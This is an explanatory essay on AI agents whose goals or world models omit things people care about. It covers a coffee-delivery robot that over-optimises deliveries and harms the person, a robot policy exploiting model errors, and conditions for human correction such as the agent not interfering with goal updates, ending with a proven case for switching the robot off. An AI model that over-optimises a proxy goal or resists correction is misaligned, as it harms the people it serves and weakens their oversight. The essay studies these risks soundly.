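Even an agent with perfect predictions can do harm if its goal omits something people care about. Suppose someone values *d* deliveries of coffee a day at 6√*d*, so that each cup adds less than the one before. A clean office is worth 10 to them, and each delivery brings in mud that lowers this by 1. The robot's goal mentions only deliveries:

| Deliveries a day | Value of the coffee | Value of cleanliness | Total |
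|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| 36 | 36 | −26 | 10 |
| 100 | 60 | −90 | −30 |

The person benefits at first, but a robot that keeps increasing deliveries eventually leaves them worse off than if it had done nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that this happens under general conditions. The person wants more of every attribute of the world that matters to them, but limited resources force trade-offs. The robot's goal is fixed, covers only some of the attributes, and always favours more of those. If the robot optimises it without end, the total value to the person eventually falls below any given level, provided that:

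- pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level; and
- at least one attribute missing from the goal can fall far enough.

The example shows why both provisos matter. If each cup were worth 2 regardless of how many there were, the total would be 10 + *d* and the robot could safely ignore the mud. If the value of cleanliness could not fall below −5, the total would still be about 18 when cleanliness reached that limit.

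Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, drop the assumption that the goal omits whole attributes. Their agent's goal can score every outcome but contains limited information about what its designers want. They prove that a safe goal for a very capable agent needs at least *D* ÷ *a* bits of this information. Here *a* is the highest chance such an agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in, and *D* grows as good outcomes become rarer. *D* is divided by *a* because any one safe outcome may prove unattainable, so the designers have to provide for many others.

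How alarming this is depends on the numbers. Suppose outcomes are worth between 0 and 1, a safe agent must average at least 0.5, and an agent pursuing an unrelated goal would score about 0.01. *D* is then about 2.3 bits. If *a* is one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, less than a typical phone photo. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers, since describing one outcome for a programming agent might take terabytes, but they do not measure this. Their main theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other is. A second version allows such inferences within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups.

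They also show that a goal containing very little information can be useful to an agent that optimises less hard. In the table, the robot would do the most good by stopping at nine deliveries, though its goal does not specify that limit.

### Monitoring and replanning

A robot's model can leave out causes or harms. The robot may have no concept of a power cut, but a power cut affects something it does represent, such as whether the lift works. Mud on the carpet is a harm that may change nothing the robot represents. Many remedies help with omitted causes but not with omitted harms.

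An agent that checks its progress can recover from an omitted cause without understanding it. If the lift does not come, the robot can take the stairs, even if its model leaves out fuses. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) measured the benefit of such checks in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, using sixteen simulated tasks for a robot arm. When the arm predicted five steps ahead towards a distant goal, it succeeded in 23% of attempts without feedback and in 30% when it replanned from new observations. Predicting as far as the goal raised this to 47%, and nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration raised it to 76%.

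Replanning cannot make up for not planning far enough ahead. When Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which predicts perfectly, success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty. A replanning agent may also repeat its mistake. If movers have reserved the lift and the robot has no concept of reservations, it may keep choosing the lift each time it replans.

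According to Smith, an agent that learns from feedback needs adequate senses, the ability to revise its concepts, and the chance to recover from mistakes. A robot that cannot detect mud cannot correct for muddy wheels, and one that falls down a lift shaft cannot replan. When failure is tolerable, engineers can supply the new concepts or data. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy exploited errors in its model, so the researchers ran the policy on the real robot and used the recordings to correct the model.

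An agent cannot always rely on its uncertainty estimates to decide when to check, because its model can lose important information without those estimates reflecting the loss. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) describes a simulated car whose predictions gradually lost information about obstacles over fifteen imagined steps. Its uncertainty estimate was no better than chance at indicating where the obstacles were. The result comes from a single training run.

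### Unfinished plans and plans that need not be the best

In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that plans are normally partial, and that this is reasonable because people have limited time to think and cannot foresee much. Someone can decide in January to attend a conference in May, which lets them coordinate with others and rule out conflicting engagements. They can choose a train later, when they have better information.

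Similarly, the robot can decide to go upstairs but wait until it reaches the lift to choose a route. Waiting helps if the robot can then see whether the lift works, but not with a crowd it cannot represent, unless someone extends its vocabulary in the meantime. Waiting can also remove options, as when the cheap train tickets sell out.

In *Against Optimality*, Pollock rejects the search for a best plan. Suppose a robot can deliver a document to office 1 or office 2, and office 1 is slightly better. Delivering it to office 2 and then recharging the battery may be better than just delivering it to office 1. Delivering it to office 1 and then recharging is better still, and the robot could add more useful errands to that plan. No plan of limited scope is optimal, because adding to it can nearly always improve it. A plan for the robot's whole existence would leave nothing to add, but it would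 have to cover 2³⁰⁰ situations (about 10⁹⁰) if the robot had just 300 yes-or-no features to consider.

Pollock's alternative is a master plan that combines everything the agent has decided to do. The agent makes any change that raises the master plan's expected value, acts on the best plan it has found so far, and keeps looking for improvements. This differs from settling for any plan above a fixed standard, because the agent always replaces a good plan when it finds a better one.

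The advice suits an agent with limited time, but it does not remove the optimiser's curse. Suppose the agent considers 100 changes to separate parts of its master plan, each with a true gain of zero, and estimates each gain with a standard normal error. About half will look like improvements, with an average predicted gain of 0.8. The agent will make those changes, expect a total gain of about 40, and gain nothing. It would make fewer mistakes if it required a larger predicted gain before each change. The agents in *Second Thoughts* (2026), for example, depart from their usual behaviour only if the predicted advantage exceeds the variation among repeated predictions for that behaviour, although repeated predictions from one model all share its omissions.

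### Limiting side effects

If a goal is bound to omit something, a designer can tell the agent to change as little as possible beyond what the goal mentions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the agent keeps every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was, and the goal values the mentioned attributes as the person does, then any improvement by the goal's measure also benefits the person. In the coffee example, however, every delivery brings in some mud, so this strict rule forbids all deliveries.

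A penalty for side effects is more flexible. One proposal, by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, compares the predicted state of the world with what it would have been if the agent had never existed. But a robot can calculate a penalty only for changes it represents. If its model has no variable for the carpet, the robot receives no penalty for muddying it. Penalising something general, such as the number of trips, would limit harms that nobody has listed, but it would reduce useful deliveries. Keeping an agent close to behaviour that has proved safe can also limit unlisted harms, as long as the surroundings stay similar.

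People who regularly correct the agent can catch harms that it cannot express, because they may notice the mud themselves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can keep benefiting by repeatedly updating the agent's goal to cover the attributes that currently matter most. This requires that the agent not waste resources, change the world faster than the person can react, or interfere with the updates. The person must also notice the harm, which is easier with mud than with a slow loss of trust among colleagues.

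### Choosing when no hypothesis is true

A Bayesian learner normally assumes that one of its hypotheses is true. If none is, its belief tends to concentrate on whichever fits the data best, and it can become almost certain of something false. One response is to consider a range of probabilities and choose the plan with the best worst case, a rule called maximin. The robot that knew only that a working lift is crowded between 10% and 40% of the time would take the stairs, because at 40% the lift is worth less than the stairs.

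Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, extends this idea to learning. In its simplest form, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. One hypothesis might be that the stairs take four minutes, with no restriction on how the lift behaves. The agent plans for the worst case a hypothesis allows. If the world fits one of the agent's hypotheses, then under suitable conditions the agent can learn to do at least as well as that hypothesis guarantees, even though none of its hypotheses describes the whole world.

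This is the only one of these remedies designed for an agent that can never represent the true world, and it deals well with some omitted causes. A power cut that stops the lift does not affect a guarantee based on the stairs alone, but a locked door on the stairs does, unless another hypothesis allows for it. The theory does not protect against harms, such as mud, that the agent's own standard of value omits, because that standard determines which case is worst.

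If an agent's set of possibilities includes every conceivable harm, no action is safe. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a robot that may waste resources could do unlimited damage to the attributes its goal omits in return for a tiny gain in the others. They prove that the person's maximin choice is then to switch the robot off immediately.
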